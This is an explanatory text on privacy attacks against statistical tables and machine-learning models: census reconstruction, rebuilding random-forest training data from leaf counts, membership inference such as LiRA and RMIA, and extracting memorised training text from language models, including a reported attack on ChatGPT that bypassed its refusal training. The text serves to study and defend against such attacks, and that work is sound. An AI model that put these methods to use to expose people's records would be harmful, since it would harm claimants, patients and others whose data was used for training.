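Critics had already objected that many of these matches would have happened by chance. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, simulated blocks and found that a randomly chosen age and sex matched someone on the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block is correct for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two rates gives about 41%, not far below the 46.48% the Bureau had reported at the time.

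Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, used only a person's address to guess their race and ethnicity, choosing the most common ones on the block. This matched the 75% average precision of the Bureau's attack and covered more people, even with tables that the Bureau had protected with differential privacy. Francis concluded that the Bureau was counting ordinary statistical inference as a loss of privacy. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables and that the Bureau had tested only one.

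Abowd and colleagues answered Muralidhar by calculating, for each block, the largest share of records that could differ between any two solutions. With ages grouped into bands, the share was zero in 70% of blocks, which are home to 97 million people. Each of those blocks has only one possible set of records, and an attacker can establish this from public tables alone. Across the country, at most 20.1% of records could differ.

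National figures from Abowd and colleagues support the critics on guesswork. When the team linked the reconstructed records to names in commercial databases, 41.2% of the links were correct. Guessing each block's most common race and ethnicity was correct 45.9% of the time.

In reply, they tested the reconstruction on people who differ from their neighbours. These were people in the exactly solved blocks who were the only person there of their sex and age band, and whose race or ethnicity was not the most common one. For them, the reconstruction was right 95% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing the most common value and 21% for guessing in proportion to the block's make-up. The 21% is the fairer comparison, because the test selects people for whom guessing the most common value fails almost by design. The gap is still large, and it comes from these people's own responses, without which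 the tables would have held no information about the only person of that age and sex in the block.

The critics were right about the average person, but the Bureau was right about the exceptions. Jarmin and colleagues agree with Francis that inference from general patterns is not a breach. The two sides disagree about whether the exceptions justified the Bureau's response. Ruggles and Van Riper doubt that an intruder would go to this trouble to learn people's ages and races, when much of that information is already available in voter rolls and property records. Their doubt is reasonable for a census, but less so for a table of diagnoses, debts or immigration decisions.

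### Why a saved forest contains counts

To build a decision tree for the benefits agency, software looks for the question that best separates overpaid claims from correct ones, such as whether the rent is above £150. It sends each training record down the "yes" or "no" branch and repeats the process within each branch. A branch ends in a leaf when all its records have the same outcome or when it reaches a depth limit.

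A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees, often 100. The trees differ because each question can use only a random selection of the columns. Forests work well on tables that hold different kinds of facts about people, and are often used for fraud and risk scoring.

Each leaf stores the number of training records of each outcome that reached it, and the model calculates predictions from these counts. If three overpaid claims and one correct claim reached a leaf, the model gives new claims that reach it a 75% probability of overpayment. Scikit-learn, a widely used free software library, also stores these counts at every question in the tree. A saved forest of 100 trees therefore contains 100 overlapping sets of exact totals about the same people, much like a census bureau's tables.

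Fredrikson and colleagues used the counts in a single published tree to infer one fact about a known person. Using many trees together is harder. One tree may show that two overpaid claimants have high rents and another that two have large families, but neither shows whether these are the same two people. In *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024) found a way to match records across trees.

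### Four records and two trees

The example has four records, each with four yes-or-no facts (f₁ to f₄, where 1 means yes) and an outcome. At first, the attacker knows none of the values below. The values in brackets are still unknown after the steps that follow.

| Record | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0) | 0 | 0 | (1) | 0 |
| B | (1) | 0 | 0 | (0) | 0 |
| C | (0) | 1 | (0) | (0) | 1 |
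| D | (1) | 0 | 1 | (1) | 1 |

The software built two trees from this table. Tree 1 never used f₁ and tree 2 never used f₃. The counts show two records with each outcome, and the attacker reasons as follows:

1. In tree 1, both records with outcome 0 end in the leaf for f₂ = 0 and f₃ = 0. That fixes two values in each of them.
2. In tree 2, one record with outcome 1 has f₂ = 1 and the other has f₂ = 0. That fixes one value in each.
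3. The record with outcome 1 and f₂ = 0 must have f₃ = 1. If its f₃ were 0, tree 1 would have sent it to the leaf in step 1, where the count for outcome 1 is zero.

These counts determine seven of the 16 values. Step 3 matters most for the general attack because it uses a count from one tree to learn something about a record that the attacker singled out in another. Each additional tree adds counts that all the records must satisfy at the same time.

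### The general attack

With 100 records and 100 trees, nobody could do this by hand. Ferry and colleagues turn it into a puzzle for a constraint solver, general-purpose software that also handles timetables and delivery routes. The unknowns are every value of every record, and the leaf that each record reached in each tree. If each tree used every record exactly once, the solution has to obey two main rules. For every tree t, leaf v and outcome c,

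number of records with outcome c placed in leaf v = n(t, v, c)

where n(t, v, c) is the count in the model's file. In addition, a record placed in a leaf must satisfy every condition on the path to it. The solver tries a value, works out what follows from it, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction.

Rebuilding the table is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. This gives little protection in practice, because a large forest supplies so many overlapping counts that the solver can rule out most possibilities early.

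Bootstrap sampling makes the table much harder to rebuild. Many forests use it to make their trees more varied, and software often turns it on by default. For each tree, the software draws a new training set at random from the original table, putting each record back after drawing it. With a table of 100 records, about 37 will be missing from any given tree's training set, and others will appear two or three times. A count of four might mean four people, or one person drawn four times.

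Many different tables can now fit the counts, so the solver looks for the likeliest. It uses the known odds of drawing a record b times, p(b), and chooses the solution that maximises

Σ log p(b)

over all records and trees. A solution in which one record appears six times in a tree scores badly because such a draw is rare.

### Tests on court, census and credit records

Ferry and colleagues used three public datasets. The COMPAS data covers 7,206 people with criminal records in Broward County, Florida, and the models predicted whether they would reoffend. The other two were an extract from the 1994 US census, used to predict high incomes, and a set of credit-card accounts, used to predict defaults. In each run, the researchers trained a forest on 100 randomly drawn records and tried to rebuild them. They paired each rebuilt record with a real one to make the overall match as close as possible,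 then calculated the share of values that were wrong.

For the deepest forests trained without bootstrap sampling, the solver rebuilt every value in every record of all three datasets. With 100 trees of unlimited depth, this took less than three and a half minutes on average for each dataset.

With bootstrap sampling, the attack recovered about 90% to 95% of the values, and adding more trees did not eliminate the errors. Most runs used up their five hours of computing time, and on the credit data four of the five attempts against the largest forests found no solution. To find out why, the researchers gave the solver the true table, had it work out the most likely number of times each record had reached each leaf, and then rebuilt the table from those numbers alone. The error fell close to zero, so the main difficulty is working out which records each tree used.

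The 90% to 95% figure needs the same scrutiny as the census match rates. Ferry and colleagues compared their attack with filling in each value at random. An attacker who knew, for example, that few defendants are over 60 would guess much better, and so could achieve part of the 90% to 95% without the model. The figure also counts individual values rather than whole records. If errors were independent, a record with 15 values, each 95% likely to be right, would be entirely correct less than half the time. Neither point weakens the zero-error result, because no amount of general knowledge about Florida defendants would let someone reproduce 100 particular records without a mistake.

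When the researchers gave the attack the true values of some fields for everyone in the table, the error on the remaining fields fell. Giving it some people's complete records did little to expose other people's records. An attacker targeting a government table is more likely to have the first kind of knowledge, since age, sex and area are often available elsewhere.

### Larger tables

In an appendix, the researchers increased the size of the table for forests trained without bootstrap sampling. The reconstruction error stayed at or very near zero, but the time needed to rebuild the table rose steeply.

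| Dataset | Yes-or-no columns | Average time, 100 records | Largest table tested | Average time, largest table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 15 | 1 min 41 s | 1,500 records | 2 h 3 min |
| 1994 census extract | 20 | 3 min 16 s | 750 records | 3 h 52 min |
| Credit-card accounts | 22 | 2 min 45 s | 500 records | 1 h 42 min |

The tests on the census and credit data stopped at these sizes because the solver's Python interface could not handle larger problems. For the court records, 1,500 was the largest size the researchers set out to test. The time grew roughly as N^1.7 for the court records and N^2.4 for the credit data, where N is the number of records. If those trends continued, the benefits agency's table of 50,000 claims would take between about a month and 12 years on the same hardware. This is only a rough guide because it extrapolates far beyond the sizes tested. It suggests that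 small tables are in more immediate danger, such as those behind a pilot scheme, a rare-disease register or a model that one local office trains for itself.

Low accuracy does not protect a model's training data. The forest trained on 1,500 court records predicted reoffending correctly for only 65% of new cases, yet the attack recovered its entire training table. An agency might drop such a model after a trial and share the file freely, assuming that a poor model contains little of value.

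### What the attacker needs

The attack requires white-box access, including the counts. A caseworker who sees only scores cannot run it, but a contractor, a partner agency or a member of the public who downloads the model for inspection might be able to. Ferry and colleagues did not test forests whose files omit the counts, but they suggest this as future work. The attacker must also know what values each column can take, which the model's documentation often lists. The number of records is usually in the file, because the counts at the top of each tree add up to it. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker does not need that number, even when differential privacy has added noise to the counts.

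The researchers also simplified the data by converting every field to yes-or-no columns and dropping some of the rarest. Real agency tables contain exact incomes, dates and rents, but a forest records only whether each value is above or below the thresholds its trees use. If the trees use rent thresholds of £148 and £155, the attack can show that a claimant's rent was between those figures, but not that it was £151.40. More rent thresholds would narrow the range.

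A rebuilt table has no names, because an agency has no reason to train a risk model on them. The attacker has to link the rows to people through the other columns, as Abowd and colleagues did using commercial databases. A widowed fisherman of 34 with five children would be easy to find. Someone who matches 20 other claimants on all of those columns would be hard to single out, but if all 21 had the same outcome, the attacker would still learn that person's outcome.

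### Boosted trees and joint training

In boosted trees, the other common kind of tree model, each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. *TimberStrike* (Di Gennaro, De Lucia and colleagues, 2025) attacks these models in federated learning, where several organisations train one model together but keep their records on their own computers. Hospitals, or agencies that cannot lawfully pool their data, might choose this arrangement to protect the people in their files.

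The attacker is one of the participants, follows the rules and studies the trees that another participant contributes. The first tree reveals the most because the model starts by giving every record the same prediction p. Each record therefore adds p(1 − p) to a total that the software stores at each leaf. If p is 0.5, each record adds 0.25, and a leaf with a total of 10 holds 40 records. From the first tree, the attacker works out how many records there are and how the outcomes divide, and drafts a table. The attacker then uses the questions in later trees to narrow the range of each value.

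On a public stroke dataset, Di Gennaro and colleagues reconstructed at least 73% of the other participant's data in each of the five systems they tested, and up to 96% when they counted only the fields that mattered most to the model. Keeping the records on separate computers therefore did not keep them private from the other participants. Because the attacker sees trees as they arrive during training, the experiment does not measure what someone could recover from a finished boosted model alone.

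## Testing whether a person's record was in the training data

An attacker without access to a model's files cannot rebuild its training table, but can still try membership inference on a record they already have, perhaps from a data breach. The attack recovers none of the record's contents, so the harm depends on what being in the training data reveals about the person.

### When membership is sensitive

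Suppose a tax authority trains a model only on people it has investigated for fraud. An employer who finds that an applicant's record was in the training data learns that the authority investigated the applicant. If the authority had used every taxpayer's return, the employer would learn only that the applicant files tax returns. An employer who finds a record in the training data of the benefits agency's risk model learns that the person claimed benefits, which some people would want to hide, but not that the agency suspected them of anything.

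*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction in medicine. Learning that a person's record was in the training data may be harmless when the data came from the general population. But the paper also cites a model, trained on cancer patients, that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work. Anyone who can show that a person's blood test was in that model's training data learns that the person has or had cancer. In a Technical University of Munich press release, *Study reveals privacy risks in medical AI* (2026), Knolle imagines a former cancer patient who had let researchers use their data. Years later, an insurer learns of this through a third party and charges the patient more, and the patient may never find out why.

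Pooling data can therefore lower this harm. If agencies combine the records of fraud suspects with everyone else's and train one model on them all, membership no longer singles out the suspects. But pooling doesn't prevent attribute inference. The pooled table may have a column that marks who was under investigation, and an attacker could try to infer its values. The protection also disappears if an agency later trains a separate model on the suspects' rows alone, which pooled data makes easy.

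### The likelihood-ratio attack

Models tend to be more confident about records they trained on, so the simplest membership test flags every record for which the model gives the true outcome a high probability. But some records are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried this test on an image classifier and found it 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the 1% of images the test rated most likely to have been in the training data, only 48% had been. Its high-confidence results were reliable only for images that had not been in the training data.

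Carlini and colleagues solved this by working out how confident a model should be about each particular record, with and without having trained on it. Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, works as follows:

1. Collect data similar to the target model's training data and train many reference models on random parts of it, half of them with the person's record and half without.
2. Send the record to each reference model and note p, the probability it gives to the record's true outcome.
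3. Convert each p to log(p / (1 − p)). This spreads out values that crowd together near 0 and 1, so that they roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve.
4. Fit one normal curve to the values from models that trained on the record and another to the values from models that did not.
5. Send the record to the target model and convert its confidence in the same way.
6. Divide the height of the "with" curve at that value by the height of the "without" curve. If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, conclude that the record was in the training data.

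Suppose that for one benefit claim the "with" curve has a mean of 2.0, the "without" curve has a mean of 1.0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. Those means correspond to confidences of about 0.88 and 0.73. If the agency's model gives the true outcome a probability of 0.87, the converted value is 1.9. The "with" curve is about five times as high as the "without" curve at that point, so this value is about five times as likely if the claim was in the training data than if it was not.

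The two curves also give a measure of how exposed the record is. The record-level AUC is the chance that a model trained on the record will be more confident about it than a model trained without it:

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each curve, and Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. For this claim,

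AUC = Φ((2.0 − 1.0) / √(0.25 + 0.25)) = Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.92

An AUC of 0.92 can overstate how reliable the attack is, because it averages over every possible threshold, including those that allow many false alarms. To limit false alarms to one in 1,000, an attacker has to set the threshold at about 2.55, and only 14% of models trained on this claim would exceed it.

LiRA takes a lot of computing. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 reference models in most of their experiments, although the same models can be used to test every target record if each record is included in half of the training sets. They also tested a version that takes less computing because its reference models are never trained on the target records. This version fits only the "without" curve and flags records on which the target model is surprisingly confident. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it detected at most a fifth fewer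 members than the full attack.

*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduced RMIA, an attack that needs only one or two reference models because it also uses other people's records. For the target record and many others from the same population, the attacker divides the target model's confidence by the reference models' average confidence. The membership score is the share of the other records whose ratios are lower than the target record's by a set margin. This comparison shows whether the target model is unusually confident about this record or just more confident than the reference models about everything. With only one reference model on a standard image dataset, RMIA's AUC was at least 25% higher than LiRA's.

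Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* that RMIA counts a narrow win over another record the same as a large one. They kept the size of each win and combined it with LiRA's two curves, which raised the detection rate by more than 25% when false alarms had to be rare.

### How many accusations are wrong

Suppose a model's training data contained 10,000 people, and an attacker tests a million candidates who include all of them. The test detects 10% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It correctly flags 1,000 of the 10,000 members. It also flags 990 of the 990,000 people who were not in the data, so about half of the accusations are wrong. In general, the share of accusations that are right, called precision, is

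precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where π is the share of candidates who are members, TPR is the detection rate and FPR is the false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, the test would wrongly flag 9,900 people, and more than nine in ten accusations would be wrong.

Precision also depends on what the attacker knew beforehand. If the attacker had already narrowed the list to one clinic's patients, so that half of the candidates were members, 99% of the people flagged by the same test with 0.1% false alarms would be members. Even in the million-person case, a flag raises the chance that someone was in the data from one in 100 to about one in two. That would not prove anything in court, but it could be enough for an insurer or a blackmailer to act on, and they could also act against the 990 people wrongly flagged.

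Published tests have often overstated how precise these attacks would be in practice, according to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel et al., 2026). Researchers usually assume that half of the candidate records were in the training data, and they set the attack's threshold using the target model's own training data, which a real attacker does not have. They have also often attacked models that were far more confident on their training data than on new data.

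Jebreel and colleagues corrected each of these in tests on image and purchase data. On one set of 60,000 small photographs, LiRA detected 10.3% of the training images at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Standard methods for reducing overfitting, such as randomly altering the training images, cut the detection rate to 2.7%. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced it to 0.5%. Neither step made the model less accurate.

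The researchers then set the threshold from reference models alone, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 0.001%. Against the models with reduced overfitting, the actual rate averaged 0.033%. When 1% of candidates were members, precision averaged 67% but varied widely between target models. The flagged records also changed a lot when the researchers retrained everything with different random choices, although the ranking of records by exposure was more stable. An agency that runs the attack once and protects only the records it flags would therefore miss others that are just as exposed.

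### Patients in seven clinical datasets

Carlini and colleagues compared two hypothetical attacks to show why average accuracy can be misleading. One always succeeds against a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy.

Knolle and colleagues looked for people like that 0.1% in hospital data. Their study appeared in *Nature* in June 2026 and covered seven datasets.

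| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | The same 14 conditions |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | Breast density |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images | Not recorded | Malignant, benign or not a growth |
| FairVision | 28,542 eye scans | 28,542 | Eye disease and its severity |
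| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 | Heart conditions |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency visits | 201,213 | Admission to hospital |

For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so every record was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from the rest. For each record, they fitted a normal curve to the confidences from each group of models and calculated the record-level AUC. A patient's score was the highest AUC among their records, because identifying one record is enough to show that the patient was in the data. The skin images have no patient identifiers, so the researchers treated each image as a different patient.

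On average, the attacks did little better than guessing. But in every dataset they were highly successful against a small group of patients, and nearly perfect against some. Chance cannot explain AUCs close to 1, because with 100 models trained on a record and 100 trained without it, the error in that record's AUC is only a few hundredths. Overfitting is not an obvious explanation either, because the researchers took steps to prevent it and the models' diagnostic accuracy was close to published results.

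The emergency-visit data, with 64 fields for each visit, most resembles an agency's table. The researchers repeated the attack with only 20 of those fields, covering age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. The attack was generally less successful, but some patients were still highly exposed. Someone who knows a patient well, or has one page of their notes, might therefore not need the whole record. Training across several hospitals without moving the records would not prevent the attack, which works on the finished model.

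Larger models exposed more patients. The table gives the share of skin images with an AUC of at least 0.95.

| Model | Size of training images | Share with near-perfect attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, about 1.5 million parameters | 64 × 64 pixels | None |
| Larger convolutional network | 64 × 64 pixels | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer | 64 × 64 pixels | 1 in 1,000 |
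| The same vision transformer | 128 × 128 pixels | 1 in 10 |

The last and largest jump in exposure came with more detailed images rather than a bigger network, so model size is only part of the explanation. The researchers used the same training settings for every model, and tuning each one separately might remove some of the exposure. The transformer trained on the more detailed images was much better at diagnosis, so a hospital would have had a reason to choose it. On the CheXpert X-rays, however, the transformers exposed more patients than the convolutional networks and were worse at diagnosis.

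Some groups were overrepresented among the most exposed patients. Knolle and colleagues compared the 1% of records with the highest AUC in each dataset with the whole dataset. In the emergency data, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, appeared 126% more often than their share of the dataset would predict. Black patients appeared 31% more often and cancer patients 18% more often. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common in the top 1% as in the whole mammogram dataset, even though the models predicted only breast density and never received the tumour findings.

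Groups that made up less than a fifth of a dataset accounted for most of the large differences. The link between group size and exposure was only weak to moderate, so other causes must also matter. The Medicaid figure comes from one hospital where other kinds of insurance were more common. A state Medicaid agency's model might not expose its patients in the same way, because nearly everyone in its data would be on Medicaid. The most exposed people there might be a different minority, such as patients with rare diagnoses.

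These results can be consistent with the weak attacks that Jebreel and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Jebreel and colleagues counted how many members LiRA caught across a whole dataset, and a rate of 0.5% could include a few people whom it catches almost every time. Knolle and colleagues measured how well the "with" and "without" curves separate for each person, using 200 models to draw them, which is more than many attackers could train. Their figures are therefore best read as showing which patients are at risk, not how many a typical attacker would identify. An agency deciding whether to release a model needs this information about individuals as well as the average. The most exposed patients also benefited when the researchers added differential privacy to training.

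### An attack on two public X-ray models

Knolle and colleagues also attacked two publicly available models from TorchXRayVision, a free software library. One was trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. The researchers used RMIA with a single reference model from the same library, trained on PadChest, a separate collection of chest X-rays. They trained no models themselves, and the attack can run on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor.

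The test used 25,000 X-rays from each of two hospital datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. In the attack on the CheXpert model, the CheXpert images were the members (images from the training data) and the MIMIC-CXR images were the non-members. The attack on the MIMIC-CXR model swapped the two. The AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65.

These figures may overstate how much the models leaked about individual patients. The two hospitals' X-rays may differ in equipment, processing and patients, so the attack could have worked partly by recognising which hospital an image came from. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, the results are not comparable with those of their other tests. They argue that a real attacker would face the same differences, which is true of someone with X-rays from many hospitals. But recognising the hospital would not help an attacker who already knows that a patient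 went there and wants to find out whether their scan was in the training data. The experiment does show that such an attack requires only modest equipment and skill.

### Language models

Differences between members and non-members have been an even bigger problem in research on language models. One popular test set, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. Attacks on it looked successful, but a simple program that counted words, without using a language model, could identify 94.7% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members, because the articles' subjects and wording had changed.

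*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer comparison. The developers of Pythia, a family of open language models, had shuffled its training text and saved copies of the models at many points during training. Wang and colleagues took a copy saved partway through, and used text it had already been trained on as members and text from later in the training run as non-members. Because the text had been shuffled, the two groups differed only by chance. Six published attacks on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, no better than guessing.

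Those attacks did not use reference models, which are very expensive to train for language. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. LiRA then did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when each model made one pass over an amount of text matched to its size, which is close to how developers usually train large models. The AUC for the largest model was 0.553. Under less typical conditions, the AUC reached 0.753 for a model of 140 million parameters that made one pass over about a million texts, far fewer than recommended for its size.

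Part of the reason is that one document among tens of millions, seen once, changes a model very little. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half of the text instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Membership in a huge collection of text is also often unclear, because a document that was left out may share long passages with documents that were included.

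In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and later stages of training. They ran 18 attacks on OLMo 2, an open family with up to 32 billion parameters, after matching members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. The best average AUC was 0.68, which two attacks reached. One of them, among the simplest tested, compares how predictable a text is to the model with how far ordinary file-compression software can shrink it. Its AUC was only 0.59 on text from the first stage of training. The easiest texts to detect were mathematics problems that the developers had selected for a later stage. When the researchers deliberately mismatched members and non-members, AUCs shifted by as much as 0.42, enough to make an attack that is no better than chance look excellent.

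An agency is more likely to fine-tune an existing language model on its own documents than to train one from scratch, and fine-tuned models can be far more exposed. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that compares a fine-tuned model with the original it came from. The attack looks only at the places in a text where the fine-tuned model's best guess for the next word, or part of a word, is wrong. If the text was in the fine-tuning data, the right answer has usually become more probable in those places than it was in the original model. The attack divides the total of the increases in probability by the total of the decreases.

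The attack's AUC was 0.98 on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, after it was fine-tuned three times on the same encyclopedia text. The attack detected 14% of members with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, slightly better than the test in the million-person example. The attack requires the original model and the probability of each word, so in this form it would not work against a chatbot that returns only text. But many agencies start from a public model, and a contractor who holds the fine-tuned files can calculate the probabilities.

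How an agency fine-tunes a model also greatly affects how many members the attack detects. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. On news articles, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the attack detected 82.6% of members when Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned all of GPT-2's parameters but only 1.5% when they used LoRA. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%, so LoRA protected the larger model much less.

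A test on a clinical model found little leakage. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) attacked Llemr, a model fine-tuned on hospital records to answer questions about patients. They compared 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data with 10,000 held out of training. The attack had an AUC of 0.539, where 0.5 is chance, and detected 1.5% of the training pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. Rewording the questions and answers made almost no difference, so an attacker would not need the exact text.

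This is less reassuring than it appears. Nemecek and colleagues did not compare Llemr with its original model or any other reference model, and Ilić and colleagues found that attacks without such a comparison missed much of the leakage. Nemecek and colleagues also judged each question separately, although an attacker might combine many questions about the same patient.

The same uncertainty applies when a person uses membership inference to try to show that an agency trained a language model on their file. A high score is poor evidence if the file would have appeared only once among millions of others, and a low score does not show that the file was absent. The evidence would be stronger if the model had been fine-tuned on a small set of documents and the person could also show the scores of similar files that were certainly not used.

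An attacker can also learn that a text was in a model's training data even when the model is unlikely to reproduce it. In one experiment, Hayes and colleagues used LiRA to pick out the 1,000 texts most likely to have been in the training data, and 713 of them had been. They estimated that, even for the easiest of those texts, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the model to continue the text word for word from its opening.

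## Extracting training text from language models

Unlike membership inference, training-data extraction does not require the attacker to already hold a record. A language model trained on caseworkers' notes may reveal a phone number, a diagnosis or a whole paragraph from those notes to someone who has never seen them.

### Why next-word training stores rare text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in a training document it gives every possible next token a probability, and the training software charges a penalty of

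−log p(true next token | all the tokens before it)

The penalty is close to zero when the model gives the true token a probability close to 1. For most text, a model can lower the penalty by learning patterns that many documents share. For example, it can learn from thousands of notes that the next word after "the claimant lives with her two" is usually "children".

A case reference made of ten random digits follows no such pattern. Guessing adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the penalty for each digit, and about 23 for the whole reference. No other note helps to reduce this, so the model can lower it only by storing the digits. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, point out that a model would get the best possible training score by memorising which token follows every opening in its training data.

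Real models stay well short of that. Carlini and colleagues studied GPT-2, whose average penalty was only about 10% lower on its training text than on new text. GPT-2 had still memorised particular strings, including some that appeared in only one training document, although repetition makes memorisation more likely. The average hid these strings, and many researchers had taken similarly small gaps as a sign that large language models memorise almost nothing.

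### Generating text and ranking it

The attack on GPT-2, published a year before LiRA, had two steps. First, the researchers generated 200,000 passages with each of three methods. The most productive method started each passage with a few words from a web page. The researchers then ranked the passages by signs of memorisation.

As in membership inference, high probability alone is a poor sign that a passage was memorised, because some text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, is easy to predict anyway. The researchers therefore looked for passages that were much more predictable to GPT-2 than to a smaller language model or a file-compression program. Among passages that GPT-2 generated without a prompt, ranking by probability alone found 9 memorised passages in 100 checked. Comparison with file compression found 59, or 67 when GPT-2 was prompted with words from the web.

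Across all the settings, the researchers checked 1,800 passages with OpenAI's help and confirmed that 604 contained memorised text. Of these, 46 named people who were not in the news and 32 gave contact details, half of them for private individuals. One gave a person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. The memorised text was all already on the public web, so the attack did little harm, but the same procedure would work on a model trained on confidential notes. Memorised text can also appear without an attack. Carlini and colleagues found a memorised passage among 1,000 sample outputs that OpenAI had published from GPT-3, GPT-2's successor.

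### With and without the preceding words

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) calls training text "discoverable" if the model produces it when given the text that comes before it in the training data, and "extractable" if an attacker can obtain it without access to the training data. A former caseworker who kept some old letters could enter the top half of one and see whether the model writes the rest, but a stranger could get only extractable text.

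Earlier studies found that many models could complete about 1% of their training data when given the preceding 50 tokens, while the attack on GPT-2 had verifiably recovered about 0.00001%. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the attack was weak or its successes were just hard to confirm. They ran a similar attack on nine models with public training data, generated a billion tokens from each, and used software to search the training data for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. Between 0.2% and 1.4% of the output was memorised, and each model produced between 365,000 and 2.9 million different memorised 50-token strings. The older attack had mostly been working, but earlier researchers had lacked a way to check its output.

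An outsider who attacks an agency's model also has difficulty confirming that its output is training text, because confidential notes are not on the web to compare with. The agency has the notes, so it can search them for the model's output before it releases the model. It should generate a lot of text for this test, because small samples can mislead. In small samples, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters seemed to have memorised more than a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion, but the order reversed with many more samples.

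The 50-token minimum, about 37 words, is meant to rule out coincidental matches. Nasr and colleagues compared recent news articles with older web text, found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, and set the minimum at twice that length. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, defends the minimum against a paper reporting that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. That paper counted matches as short as five words, pooled them from generated text about 100 times the length of the book, and used prompts that included detailed summaries of the passages. Cooper argues that many of the matches could be common phrases or come from the summaries.

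That objection is persuasive for books, but a 37-word minimum is less useful for agency records, where the damaging part may be a surname or a one-word diagnosis. A better check for such short details is again the population baseline, which is how often a model not trained on the record produces the same detail.

### Rare outputs over many tries

Chat systems usually choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same request can produce different text each time. If a particular string appears with probability p on each try, the chance that it appears at least once in n tries is

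1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model produces a string with probability 0.001 per try, a tester who tries once has a 99.9% chance of missing it. In 1,000 tries, the string appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and about 2,300 tries raise that to 90%. Hayes and colleagues estimated 230,000 attempts for their easiest texts, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 100,000 per try.

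The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a small change in each token's probability can greatly change the probability of the whole passage. A model that gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.87 writes the whole passage about once in 1,000 tries. At 0.95 per token, it does so about once in 13. A tester who can see token probabilities can calculate the probability of every sensitive passage without generating any text.

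An attacker must also pick out the real passage from hundreds of invented ones. Ranking the passages by signs of memorisation helps, as it did with GPT-2. The attacker can also check a passage's details against outside information, for example by calling a phone number it contains.

### Deployed chat models

Training a model to refuse requests does not remove the text it has memorised. Nasr and colleagues also attacked the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which at first appeared to leak about 50 times less training data than any earlier model. Under a new attack, it produced training data 150 times more often than in normal use, and they recovered more than 10,000 training examples for $200. They did not find that the same attack worked on other commercial models. They told OpenAI about the flaw and waited 90 days before publishing. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language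 Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) then used two new attacks to recover thousands of examples from popular commercial chat models.

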